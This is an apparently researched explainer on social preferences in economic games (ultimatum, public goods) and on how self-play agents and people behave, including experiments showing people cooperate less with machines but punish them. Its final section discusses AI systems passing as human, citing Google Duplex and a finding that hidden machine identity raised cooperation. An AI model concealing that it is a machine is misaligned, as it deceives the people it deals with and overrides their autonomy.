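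Finally, researchers usually test their own method against their own versions of other people's. The results of Yu and colleagues showed that those versions can badly understate how well the older methods work. Small differences between recent methods are therefore unreliable, particularly when only the inventors have measured them. The 2025 Hanabi study is a useful exception, because one of its researchers, Ross Allen, had helped invent Any-Play, which people rated poorly. This objection applies much less to the weakness of plain self-play, which several independent groups have found with people in both Overcooked and Hanabi.

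## How do people behave when interests partly conflict, and what does self-play learn instead?

Players of Overcooked and Hanabi share one score, so no player can gain at another's expense. Economists have studied how people behave when such gains are possible. Volunteers, usually anonymous to each other, play small games and are paid according to the outcome. The two best-known games, the ultimatum game and the public goods game, have simple solutions for players who care only about their own money. Self-play agents that each maximize their own reward tend to learn those solutions, while people often play differently.

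### Offers and rejections in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two people have a sum of money to divide. The proposer offers the responder a share, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

Werner Güth and colleagues ran the game in Germany in 1982 with stakes of 4 to 10 marks. Of 79 offers, 61% were between 40% and 50% of the money, and only 8% were below 20%. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) combined these results with those of later experiments. Of the 875 combined offers, 71% were between 40% and 50%, and 3.8% were below 20%. Almost nobody offered more than half. Responders often rejected low offers, and the lower the offer, the more likely they were to reject it.

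Higher stakes made little difference. In Indonesia, people divided 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for them, and 57% still offered between 40% and 50%. In a four-country comparison, responders in the United States and Slovenia rejected more offers than those in Japan and Israel. Researchers have since studied 15 very different populations and found some willingness to pay to punish unequal behaviour in all of them, though it varied greatly.

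### A dislike of unequal payoffs

Rejecting an offer costs the responder money, so money alone can't explain it. Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people also dislike unequal payoffs. If a player earns x and the other player earns y, the first player's utility, a number for how much that player likes the outcome, is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The α term applies only when the player is behind, and the β term only when the player is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. If α and β are both zero, the player cares only about money. In larger groups, the player makes this comparison with each other player and averages the results.

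The smallest offer that a responder accepts follows from this formula. Let the whole sum be 1 and the offer be s, which is less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. If the responder rejects, both get zero and the utility is zero. The responder therefore accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, or

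s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The smallest share of the money a responder will accept is 20% if α = 1/3, a third if α = 1, and 44% if α = 4. This threshold never reaches half, so the model predicts that everyone accepts an even split.

A proposer who hands over one more coin loses that coin but reduces their lead by two coins. This is worth doing for its own sake only if β is greater than 0.5. Proposers with a lower β may still make generous offers, but only because they fear rejection.

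### What self-play learns to offer and accept

Suppose an agent learns by self-play to play both roles in a game that divides 100 coins, and its reward in each role is the number of coins it gets. These payoffs push training in one direction.

1. At first, the responder accepts about half of all offers, whatever their size. The proposer earns 49.5 coins on average by offering 1 and 25 by offering 50, so training already favours low offers.
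2. When the offer is 1, accepting earns one coin and rejecting earns none, so training makes accepting more likely. Larger offers have the same effect more strongly. Rejecting never earns more than accepting.
3. Once the responder accepts nearly every positive offer, offering 1 earns the proposer about 99 coins and offering 50 earns 50. The proposer's offers fall towards 1.
4. When the offer is 0, the responder earns nothing either way, so training doesn't favour accepting it. If the responder still rejects it half the time, the proposer does better by offering 1. If the responder has come to accept everything, the proposer offers 0.

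Fehr and Schmidt point out that both of these outcomes are equilibria when there is a smallest unit of money.

The second step depends on the proposer continuing to try low offers. Suppose the responder first learns to imitate people and so rejects anything below 40. The proposer soon learns to offer 40, low offers become rare, and the responder has few chances to learn to accept them. This pair of policies is also an equilibrium, and training may stay there for a long time. But whenever the proposer tries a low offer, the responder earns fewer coins by rejecting it than by accepting it. Continued training can therefore gradually lower the threshold the responder learned from people, much as self-play gradually moves agents away from human conventions in Diplomacy.

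We can estimate how such a proposer would do with people by using the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in order to match the experiments. In it, 30% of people accept any positive offer, 30% want at least a quarter, 30% want at least a third, and 10% want at least four ninths. The table assumes that people treat the agent as they would another person.

| Coins offered out of 100 | People who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
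|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29.7 |
| 25 | 60% | 45.0 |
| 34 | 90% | 59.4 |
| 45 | 100% | 55.0 |
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 |

The self-play proposer earns about 99 coins with its own copy but only 30 with people. It could earn twice as much with people by offering 34. The acceptance rates behind these figures are rounded assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because an offer of 1 earns more than an even split only if more than half of people accept it.

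The agent does much better as a responder. If people offer it what they offer each other in Fehr and Schmidt's population, it earns about 43 coins on average, and no other way of responding would earn more in a single game. In later games, people may discover that it accepts anything and lower their offers.

This failure differs from the clashes in Hanabi, where the partner follows a different convention but shares the agent's goal of a high score. Here the person has a goal that the agent's copy never had, so explaining the agent's habit wouldn't make its low offer acceptable.

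Maximizing reward doesn't always lead to low offers. Kim, Chi and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Negotiating Agents in Dynamic Games*, studied a five-player version in which every player chooses one other player to make an offer to in each of 20 rounds. Their agent estimated how much it would gain by becoming the others' preferred partner. Its generous offers attracted more offers in return and, in several groups, reduced rejections. It earned more than human players did in nine of ten groups of simulated players. Most of the simulated players were based on human data, but the agent did not play with people.

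### Conditional cooperation

In a typical public goods game, each of four people gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group gets 1.6 tokens back but the contributor gets only 0.4. Everyone ends up with 32 tokens if all contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing, because they lose 0.6 tokens for each one they contribute, whatever the others do.

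In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, people first contributed an average of 40% to 60% of their tokens. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. People may gradually learn the selfish solution, but that isn't the only explanation for the decline.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich to state a contribution and then fill in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. In each group, the throw of a die selected one member to contribute according to their table, and the other three gave the amounts they had stated, so any entry in the table could cost real money.

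Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13, or about 30%, entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fit none of these patterns. Even the conditional cooperators favoured themselves, since only 12% of their entries were above the others' average.

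A mixture like this is enough to make contributions fall. Suppose three players each give 90% of what the other members gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6 in the next round, then 3.6, then about 2.2, even though they follow the same rule throughout. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) describes evidence that mistakes may also help explain the decline.

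Simple generosity doesn't account for the students' tables. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* explains, someone who gives because they want others to have more money, or because they enjoy giving, would be expected to give the same amount however much the others give.

Inequity aversion can explain why a person's contribution depends on the others. Let m be the amount that each token pays each member, which is 0.4 in the game above. Suppose that k of the n players contribute nothing and the rest all contribute the same amount. If one contributor gives one token less, three things change:

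- The contributor has 1 − m more tokens.
- The gap between the contributor and each of the k free riders shrinks by one token, which is worth αk/(n − 1).
- The contributor moves one token ahead of each of the other n − 1 − k contributors, which costs β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1).

Contributing can be an equilibrium if, for every contributor, the cost is at least as large as the two gains together. Rearranging gives

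k/(n − 1) ≤ (m + β − 1)/(α + β)

With no free riders, the condition is m + β ≥ 1. A single free rider can be enough to make a contributor stop. For example, if m = 0.5 and a contributor in a group of four has α = 1 and β = 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.06. One free rider makes the left-hand side 1/3, so this person stops contributing. A high α makes cooperation harder because people who hate being behind are quick to stop giving.

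Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have β = 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. With m = 0.5, a group of four can then sustain contributions only if all four members are from the 40%, a probability of about 2.6%. Even in those groups, contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. The model therefore predicts almost no cooperation in a single game. This is close to what happened in the last round, although 27% of people still gave something.

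### Paying to punish free riders

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) added a second stage to the game. After seeing what each member had contributed, players could assign punishment points, each of which took away 10% of the target's first-stage earnings. One point cost the punisher one token, but ten points for the same person cost 30. A player who cares only about money never punishes in a single game, so this stage should make no difference.

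The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and only some had the punishment rounds first. Some stayed in the same group of four, and others joined a new random group every round. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
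| New every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

People punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the group's average. In the stable groups, 89% of punishments of players who had held something back led those players to give more in the next round. Punishment was expensive at first, but the extra contributions later made up for the cost. By the last round, the stable groups earned about 20% more with punishment than without it, and the changing groups about 10% more.

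A player who stays in the same group might punish others to gain from their better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter largely ruled out this motive in a later experiment where nobody met the same person twice. Sigmund (2007) reports that contributions fell over six rounds without punishment and rose quickly over six rounds with it, although the punishers knew that only strangers would benefit from any improvement. *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* reports that people punish even when nobody will see the punishment until the session is over. This suggests that people punish partly for the sake of punishing.

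The Fehr–Schmidt model explains such punishment as a way for a contributor who has fallen behind a free rider to narrow the gap, by paying to lower the free rider's earnings. Suppose a group has four players, and taking one token from someone costs 0.2 tokens. According to the model, a single player with α above 1.5 and m + β ≥ 1 can then credibly threaten to punish free riders, even if the other three players care only about money. Those three contribute because the threat makes free riding unprofitable. A high α therefore helps cooperation when punishment is possible but harms it otherwise.

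The threat can support any common contribution from 0 to 20 tokens, so the players still have to agree on one. Fehr and Schmidt expect them to choose 20, because it is the only outcome that both treats everyone equally and earns the group the most. In the last round, 82.5% of people in the stable groups gave 20. In the groups that changed every round, contributions stayed scattered, and the most common amount, 15 tokens, came from only 14% of players. A newcomer to a group that has agreed on a contribution would need to learn that standard as well as the rules of the game.

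### When people punish the generous

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A punisher paid one token to take three from someone else. The table gives average contributions in some of the cities.

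| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The cities differed only slightly in how heavily people punished those who gave less than they did. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. In some cities it was rare, and in others people punished generous members as heavily as free riders. Groups contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). The chance to punish led to an at least weakly significant rise in contributions in only 11 of the 16 cities.

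Revenge explains some antisocial punishment, because people who had been punished in one round tended to punish high contributors more in the next. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people find tax evasion and fare dodging more acceptable. But it can't be the only cause of low contributions, because participants in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment already gave less in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

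An agent built on the Fehr–Schmidt formula would not predict antisocial punishment. A free rider is already ahead, so paying to take three tokens from a contributor makes the free rider poorer and the outcome more unequal. Fehr and Schmidt believe some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but they leave such people out of the model.

### Judging payoffs or intentions

Inequity aversion depends only on who ends up with what. In models of reciprocity, people also respond to why others acted. In economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, people want to be kind to those who mean well and to hurt those who mean harm.

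Suppose a proposer offers 20 coins out of 100. The offer looks greedy if the only alternative was to offer 50, but kind if the only alternative was to offer nothing. An inequity-averse responder gives the same answer in both cases because the split is 80 to 20 either way, while a reciprocal responder may reject the offer in the first case and accept it in the second.

For the public goods game, a simple version of reciprocity gives a player the utility

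own payoff + r × (g − g₀) × (G − g₀)

where g is the player's contribution, G is the average contribution of the others, g₀ is a contribution that counts as neither kind nor unkind, and r is the weight of reciprocity. With m = 0.4, giving one more token costs 0.6 in money and changes the last term by r(G − g₀). If g₀ is 10 and r is 0.2, the player contributes everything when the others average more than 13 tokens and nothing when they average less. Real people adjust more gradually than this, but they do respond in the same direction.

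Rabin's model covers only games between two players who choose at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but say they left them out to keep their model usable in larger groups. The two approaches often predict the same contribution from a person. Their predictions differ when someone causes a bad outcome by accident or has no better option, such as a cook who blocks a doorway because there is nowhere else to stand.

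### Self-play in the public goods game

Now suppose four copies of an agent play the public goods game once per training game, and each copy's reward is its own tokens. If all of them contribute about 10 tokens, each earns 26. A copy that happens to give 9 earns 26.6, and one that gives 11 earns 25.4. Training therefore makes lower contributions more likely at every level, until the copies give nothing and earn 20 each. Sharing one policy doesn't prevent this, because the learning algorithm reinforces each copy's action based only on that copy's own reward.

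The designer can avoid this result by rewarding every copy with the group's total. Each contributed token then raises the reward by 0.6, so the copies learn to contribute everything, whatever the others do. Neither reward, then, produces a conditional cooperator. In a group with three people who give nothing, an agent trained on the group's total would finish with 8 tokens and each of the people with 28.

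In a single anonymous game with people, the selfish agent's learned policy is a best response because it earns the agent the most money. The students in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment gave 6.7 tokens on average when they didn't know what the others would do. If three of them played with the agent, it would earn about 28 tokens and each student about 21. The students would earn less than if the agent also contributed.

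Free riding stops being the agent's best policy when people can punish. Copies that play only one round together never learn to punish, because punishing costs tokens and brings nothing back, so the agent never learns that free riders can be punished. If it gives nothing in a group where the other three give 17 tokens each, it earns 40.4 tokens in the first stage. In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, people who fell this far below the average received 6.8 punishment points, which would leave the agent with about 13 tokens. If it had also given 17, it would have earned 30.2 before any punishment.

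The same mistake appears in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. With the payoffs used earlier (−1 each if both cooperate, −3 each if both defect, and −5 for a player who cooperates alone), a self-play agent learns that the second player always defects, so it defects too and gets −3. Many people who move second return cooperation and punish defection by defecting. If a person returns cooperation with probability q, cooperating first gets −5 + 4q on average, which is better than −3 when q is more than half. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people who move first cooperate much more often than people who choose at the same time.

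### Repetition and the choice of equilibrium

Repeated play gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate. Suppose all four copies contribute g tokens each round, and agree to give nothing forever after anyone gives less. Each then earns 20 + 0.6g per round. A copy that gives nothing in one round earns 20 + 1.2g in that round and 20 in every round afterwards. With discount factor γ, cooperating is at least as good if

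0.6g/(1 − γ) ≥ 1.2g

γ must therefore be at least 0.5, and it is usually set to 0.99. The amount g cancels out, so any common contribution from 0 to 20 can be an equilibrium. Many other arrangements can be too, such as taking turns or forgiving a low contribution after a few rounds.

This brings back the problem of conventions, now combined with a conflict of interest. One training run might settle on contributing 20 tokens and another on 5, and agents from the second run would be free riders by the first run's standard. Self-play may also never find a cooperative arrangement. Early in training, the other copies' contributions don't yet depend on what anyone did before, so an agent earns more by giving less. Cooperation may mostly disappear before the copies can learn to reward it. Simple learners drift toward hunting hare in the Stag Hunt for a similar reason.

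The cooperative equilibria exist only when the game has no known last round. If everyone knows when the game ends, selfish players have no reason to contribute in the last round, then none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fehr and Gächter told their participants exactly how many rounds there would be, and the stable groups with punishment still gave 18.2 tokens in the last round.

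### Could people simply be confused?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported in 2016 that people appear to cooperate conditionally with computers too, and attributed this to confusion. Contributing to a group of computers helps no other person, so concern for others can't explain these contributions. If the same confusion produces conditional cooperation between people, then much of the evidence for social preferences is weaker than it seems.

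Cox, Karam and Murphy (2017), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, looked for the same effect in games that leave less room for confusion. Each of 93 students chose once in each of three games. Some played with each other, and the rest played against choices recorded from the first group, knowing that nobody else would be paid. In every game, two cooperators earned £5 each, two defectors earned £1 each, and someone who cooperated alone earned nothing. Only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator differed between games.

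| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| £7 (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 27% | 22% |
| £5 | 50% | 45% |
| £3 (Stag Hunt) | 80% | 78% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that social preferences are not the main reason people cooperate in such games, but their result is less decisive than that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so concern for others could explain most of the cooperation or none of it. They estimate that they would need more than a thousand people in each group to detect a difference this small.

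Fischbacher and colleagues had tried to prevent confusion by asking ten questions about the payoffs, which every student eventually answered correctly. But someone can calculate the payoffs in an example without noticing that giving nothing always earns the most. *Homo reciprocans, Homo egualis, and Other Contributors to the Human Behavioral Repertoire*, a textbook chapter, offers a different reply, arguing that participants treat an unfamiliar experiment like a familiar situation and follow their habits from that situation. For example, when ultimatum players earn money for a team instead of themselves, proposers offer much less and responders very rarely reject a positive offer. On this view, people who cooperate with a computer are following a habit they learned with other people.

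Confusion should fade with practice or a better explanation, while a habit may last as long as the situation looks familiar. The difference hardly matters for an agent meeting a person for the first time, because it has to predict the same behaviour either way.

Confusion does not explain punishment well. In one of Fehr and Gächter's sessions, students first played ten rounds without punishment, and their contributions gradually fell to about 2 tokens. They had evidently understood that contributing loses money. Yet their contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, and rose to 13 tokens. Confusion also does not easily explain why a person would turn down a fifth of three months' income in a game with only one decision.

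### The dispute over the Fehr–Schmidt model

It is easier to show that people reject offers and punish others than to establish which formula explains why. Binmore and Shaked argue in *Experimental Economics* that the data don't support Fehr and Schmidt's claims for inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt (2010) reply in *On inequity aversion* that this criticism is unsubstantiated, and Eckel and Gintis (2009) call it deeply flawed in *Blaming the Messenger*. Binmore and Shaked answer that neither reply disputes any of the facts they set out.

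Much of the disagreement is about how well one set of parameter values can explain behaviour in several games. Fehr and Schmidt chose their values of α and β to fit the ultimatum game and then applied them to others. In the ultimatum game, we can learn something about a proposer's β from the offer and about a responder's α from a rejection. If each person plays only one role, we can't tell from the data whether the people who hate being behind also dislike being ahead, yet the model's punishers need both traits. The formula also predicts average behaviour better than the same person's behaviour across games.

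The value of β is especially uncertain. Any proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, so values of 0.55 and 0.6 lead to the same offer. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6 for the people who split evenly. That is the lowest value at which m + β reaches 1 in Fehr and Gächter's game, where m is 0.4. With β = 0.55, the same people would still make fair offers in the ultimatum game, but without the threat of punishment they would contribute nothing to the public good, even if everyone else gave everything.

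## Do people treat machines as they treat each other?

Offering 34 of 100 coins looked like the best choice for an agent in the ultimatum game, assuming people respond to an agent as they would to another person. Economists measured most of the preferences behind that estimate in games between people. When researchers had people play with a machine, or falsely told them they were playing with one, people were often less generous but about as willing to punish.

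### Less cooperation with a known machine

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner. Half played with a person and half with S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest, to separate the effect of how a machine plays from the effect of knowing that it is a machine.

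People cooperated with S++ in 46% of their decisions, compared with 41% when their partner was a person. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a machine, whether or not it was one, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. S++ did better than real people only when participants thought it was a person.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even between differently labeled partners who had made the same choices up to then. People started out about as willing to cooperate with a machine as with a person, but they returned the machine's cooperation less often.

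The program's own learning may have widened the gap later. S++ has a target payoff, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and drops when the partner defects. The program does less to restore cooperation as the target drops, and the target dropped furthest when people knew they were playing with a program.

Cooperating less probably cost people money too, since those who cooperated more with S++ also earned more (r = 0.58). Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated the program like a human. These people behaved almost exactly like those who hadn't received the advice.

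### Exploiting a machine that people expect to be kind

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues found that people cooperated less with AI partners than with other people, even though they expected both to cooperate equally. Participants cooperated less with the AI only when this served their own interests. The study included nine experiments with four classic social dilemmas and a new game called Reciprocity, according to a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder.

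That last condition matters because people who distrust their partner would also hunt hare in the Stag Hunt, while those who want to exploit a cooperative partner have a reason to defect only in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants also said they felt guilty after exploiting a person, but not after exploiting an AI.

In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, senior author Ophelia Deroy says that people will use a robot for their own ends once they realize it will cooperate no matter what. She worries that self-driving cars could get stuck at the side of the road because nobody lets them in. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, cite evidence that drivers already yield to such cars less often than to other drivers. In their own experiment, people cooperated less with language-model agents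 that always cooperated than with other people, but they cooperated as much with agents told to be fair as with people.

### One machine in a group, or three

Some of these results could still depend on how a particular machine plays. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, avoided this problem by using only human players. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, and the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. In the basic version of the game, these participants contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round (95% confidence interval).

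In a side test, the researchers told people that only one or two of the others were machines. Contributions were then no different from those in groups that people believed were entirely human.

*Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) also found no evidence that people cooperate less when told their group includes an AI. The researchers put three people and a bot in each group for ten rounds and described the bot as either a person or an AI. Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and fell to between 30 and 40, with no significant difference between the labels. The data from 236 people were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about 4 tokens. The researchers had predicted lower cooperation with the AI.

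The bot's behaviour also made little difference. Some bots contributed everything, some nothing, and some matched the group's previous average, yet people gave similar amounts in each case. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done and had no way to reward or punish it individually. The experiment gives good evidence that one labelled machine doesn't spoil cooperation in a group, but little evidence about how people treat a machine they deal with directly.

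### Paying to punish an algorithm

People are less generous to machines than to each other, but they still punish them. For *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam (2026) ran a pilot study, four main studies and a supplementary one, and found that people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports that more than 6,000 people took part, and that they gave up their own money to retaliate against unfair machines as often as against unfair humans and were about as angry at both.

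It is less clear whether punishing a machine is as satisfying as punishing a person. In Eng and Yam's first study, people felt a weaker sense of justice after punishing a machine than a person, but the second and third studies replicated only some of the findings. The machine's reaction seems to matter. According to Dolan, people felt more strongly that justice had been done when the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers.

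Makovi and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison of reward and punishment. In some groups, players could pay to reward or punish each other player after every round. Each group had 240 opportunities to do this over the game, and the table shows how often players used them.

| Action and what was available | Partners believed human | Partners believed machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, when only rewards were available | 73% | 47% |
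| Reward, when both were available | 46% | 31% |
| Punishment, when only punishment was available | 2% | about 4% |
| Punishment, when both were available | 3% | about 4% |

People rewarded supposed machines much less, but punished them at least as often. Some of this may reflect lower contributions in the groups with supposed machines, which gave players less to reward and more to punish. Punishment was too rare for the statistical model to work, so the small differences in the bottom two rows mean little.

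People who only watch an injustice may react differently from its victims. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were even more forgiving when told that the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data. In Eng and Yam's studies, by contrast, people could retaliate against a machine that had treated them unfairly.

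### When other people may be using AI

AI can also change how people treat each other. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, a working paper from the universities of Bonn and Cologne, tested this with participants from Bonn's laboratory pool, who played the usual public goods game once with 20 tokens each. Participants in the main comparison could not use AI themselves. The researchers told some of them that nobody in their group could use it, and others that the ban did not apply to everyone.

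Contributions fell about 22%, from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens, when others might use AI. (The paper gives 29%, which is the difference divided by the lower figure.) But the share of conditional cooperators stayed largely stable, as measured with the same kind of table the Zurich students filled in.

Conditional cooperators who expect less from others can give less without changing their rule. This would explain the result, but the evidence is incomplete. In the public goods game, the contribution participants thought others would consider appropriate fell significantly, but the contribution they expected others to make did not. Participants also felt more socially distant from people who might use AI.

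The second game was closer to pure coordination. Each player put between 0 and 20 hours into a joint project and earned one coin for each hour kept back. Everyone also received 1.6 coins for each hour given by the player who gave least. If you expect the lowest contribution among the other players to be 10, giving 10 earns you 26 coins and giving 12 earns only 24, so the best choice is to match the minimum. Everyone giving 20 is an equilibrium that pays 32 coins each, and everyone giving nothing is another that pays 20 each.

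In this game, people gave 10.4 hours when others might use AI and 12.62 when nobody could, although Atella-Suri and Kube had thought that AI advice might help by pointing players to the best equilibrium. Here the players did expect less effort from the others. Nobody can gain from a partner's high effort by giving less than the minimum, so a wish to exploit others can't explain the drop. The result suggests that expectations about AI could hurt coordination even in games where the players want the same thing, such as Overcooked.

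### Who receives the money?

A machine has no use for money, so a person may reasonably want to know who gets its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis reviewed more than 160 studies and found drastic differences in how machines' payoffs worked and in what participants knew about them.

*Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports an experiment with 1,198 people that varied what they were told about who would receive the machine's payoff. One of the games was the dictator game, in which a person decides how much money to give a partner. People were willing to share almost twice as much when they were told that another person would receive the machine's payoff as when they were told nothing about it. Without that information, people tended to believe whatever justified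 keeping more for themselves.

This may explain why the penalty appeared in groups with three supposed machines but not in mixed groups. A token contributed to a mixed group still benefits other people, but someone grouped with three machines may think nobody else gains. Neither group experiment varied who received the machines' earnings, so this explanation is still a guess. It also can't explain the Bonn result, where every player was a person and kept their own earnings.

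Repetition doesn't explain the differences well. The penalty appeared over 20 and 50 rounds, so repeated play with a supposed machine did not remove it. The drop in the Bonn experiment came in a single round.

The evidence conflicts on how people respond when they are unsure whether an AI is involved. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) covers a study by Dvorak and colleagues in which a language model could make decisions for a human partner. As Atella-Suri and Kube summarize it, fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination fell when people knew that the AI was deciding, but not when they were unsure. In the Bonn experiment, the possibility that others would consult AI was enough to cause a decline. Unequal access may explain the difference, because participants there knew that others had a tool they were not allowed to use. A third experiment,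 by Shen and colleagues (2025), gave only one player an AI assistant. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, but players without the assistant saw the others as more competitive and less warm.

### Guilt towards machines, and anger at them

The split between generosity and punishment may arise because the two depend on different judgements. Psychologists distinguish agency, the ability to plan and act on purpose, from experience, the ability to feel. Dolan uses this distinction to explain the punishment studies. Someone who credits a machine with agency can blame it for an unfair offer. But a machine without experience can't suffer, so there is less reason to feel guilty about exploiting it. It also can't feel its punishment, which may be why punishing it is sometimes less satisfying.

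The Fehr–Schmidt formula can represent this with a separate β for machines. Suppose someone has α = 1 towards everyone, but β = 0.6 towards people and 0.2 towards machines. This person rejects offers below a third from people and machines alike, because β doesn't affect that threshold. But in the public goods game with a return of 0.4 per token, where contributing requires a β of at least 0.6, they would contribute alongside generous people but not alongside equally generous machines. These values are invented, and the formula doesn't explain why anyone would mind getting less than a machine.

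Culture may affect both judgements. *Behavioral economics for AI-augmented scenarios* (Tuloisela, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that reviews this literature, cites research suggesting that people in eastern cultures more often see AI as having a spirit or soul. If that makes a machine seem able to feel, the generosity gap could be smaller there. Punishment between people varies so much from city to city that a designer shouldn't assume figures for machines from one country apply in another.

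### What a designer can and can't predict

Data from games between people should be a reasonable guide to how people will respond to an agent's unfair offers. When an agent proposes a split, people will probably reject a very low offer about as often as they would from a person, so the agent still does better to offer a substantial share.

The same data will probably overestimate how much people give the agent. The earlier estimate of 43 coins for a responder that accepts everything may be too high even for a first meeting, because getting more than the other player may bother people less when that player is a machine.

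Even a small drop in people's willingness to cooperate with machines can change an agent's best policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, cooperating first beats defecting only if more than half of people cooperate in return. If 60% do so with a person, cooperating first is worth −2.6 to that person, compared with −3 for defecting. If only 50% do so with a machine, both choices are worth −3. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also found a ten-point drop, although their game was repeated and had different payoffs.

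A human proxy cloned from games between people has the same weakness. It will return cooperation as people do with each other, so an agent trained with it will learn to rely on more goodwill than it is likely to get. Recording people who know they are playing with a machine would be better. Letting the agent learn during play only partly solves the problem, because an agent that gives up on cooperation in response to defection, as S++ tended to, can make the low cooperation permanent.

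The rules of the interaction can also help. In Makovi and colleagues' experiment, the penalty persisted when players could only reward or only punish each other, but was no longer clear when they could do both. With rewards alone, people who got two or three rewards from supposed machines cut their next contribution, apparently to see how little they could give and still be rewarded. They did not do this when punishment was also possible. This explanation is exploratory, and the gap may not have closed fully, since its confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens. The gap may also have narrowed partly because contributions between supposed humans fell. Compared with having only one option, having both lowered those contributions by 1.0 token (p = .17) and raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 (p = .025).

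### Should a machine pass as a person?

A designer could avoid the penalty by letting people think the machine is human. Google Duplex, a voice assistant that booked appointments by phone, imitated human speech, including the "ums", and critics called this deceitful. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, hiding the machine's identity increased cooperation, which advice had failed to do, and people generally earned more when there was more cooperation.

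Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with such machines can decide whether this benefit justifies deception, because deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to auditioning musicians behind a screen, which reduced discrimination and helped orchestras choose better players. They accept that hidden machines are harder to justify, partly because the jury at an audition knows the screen is there.

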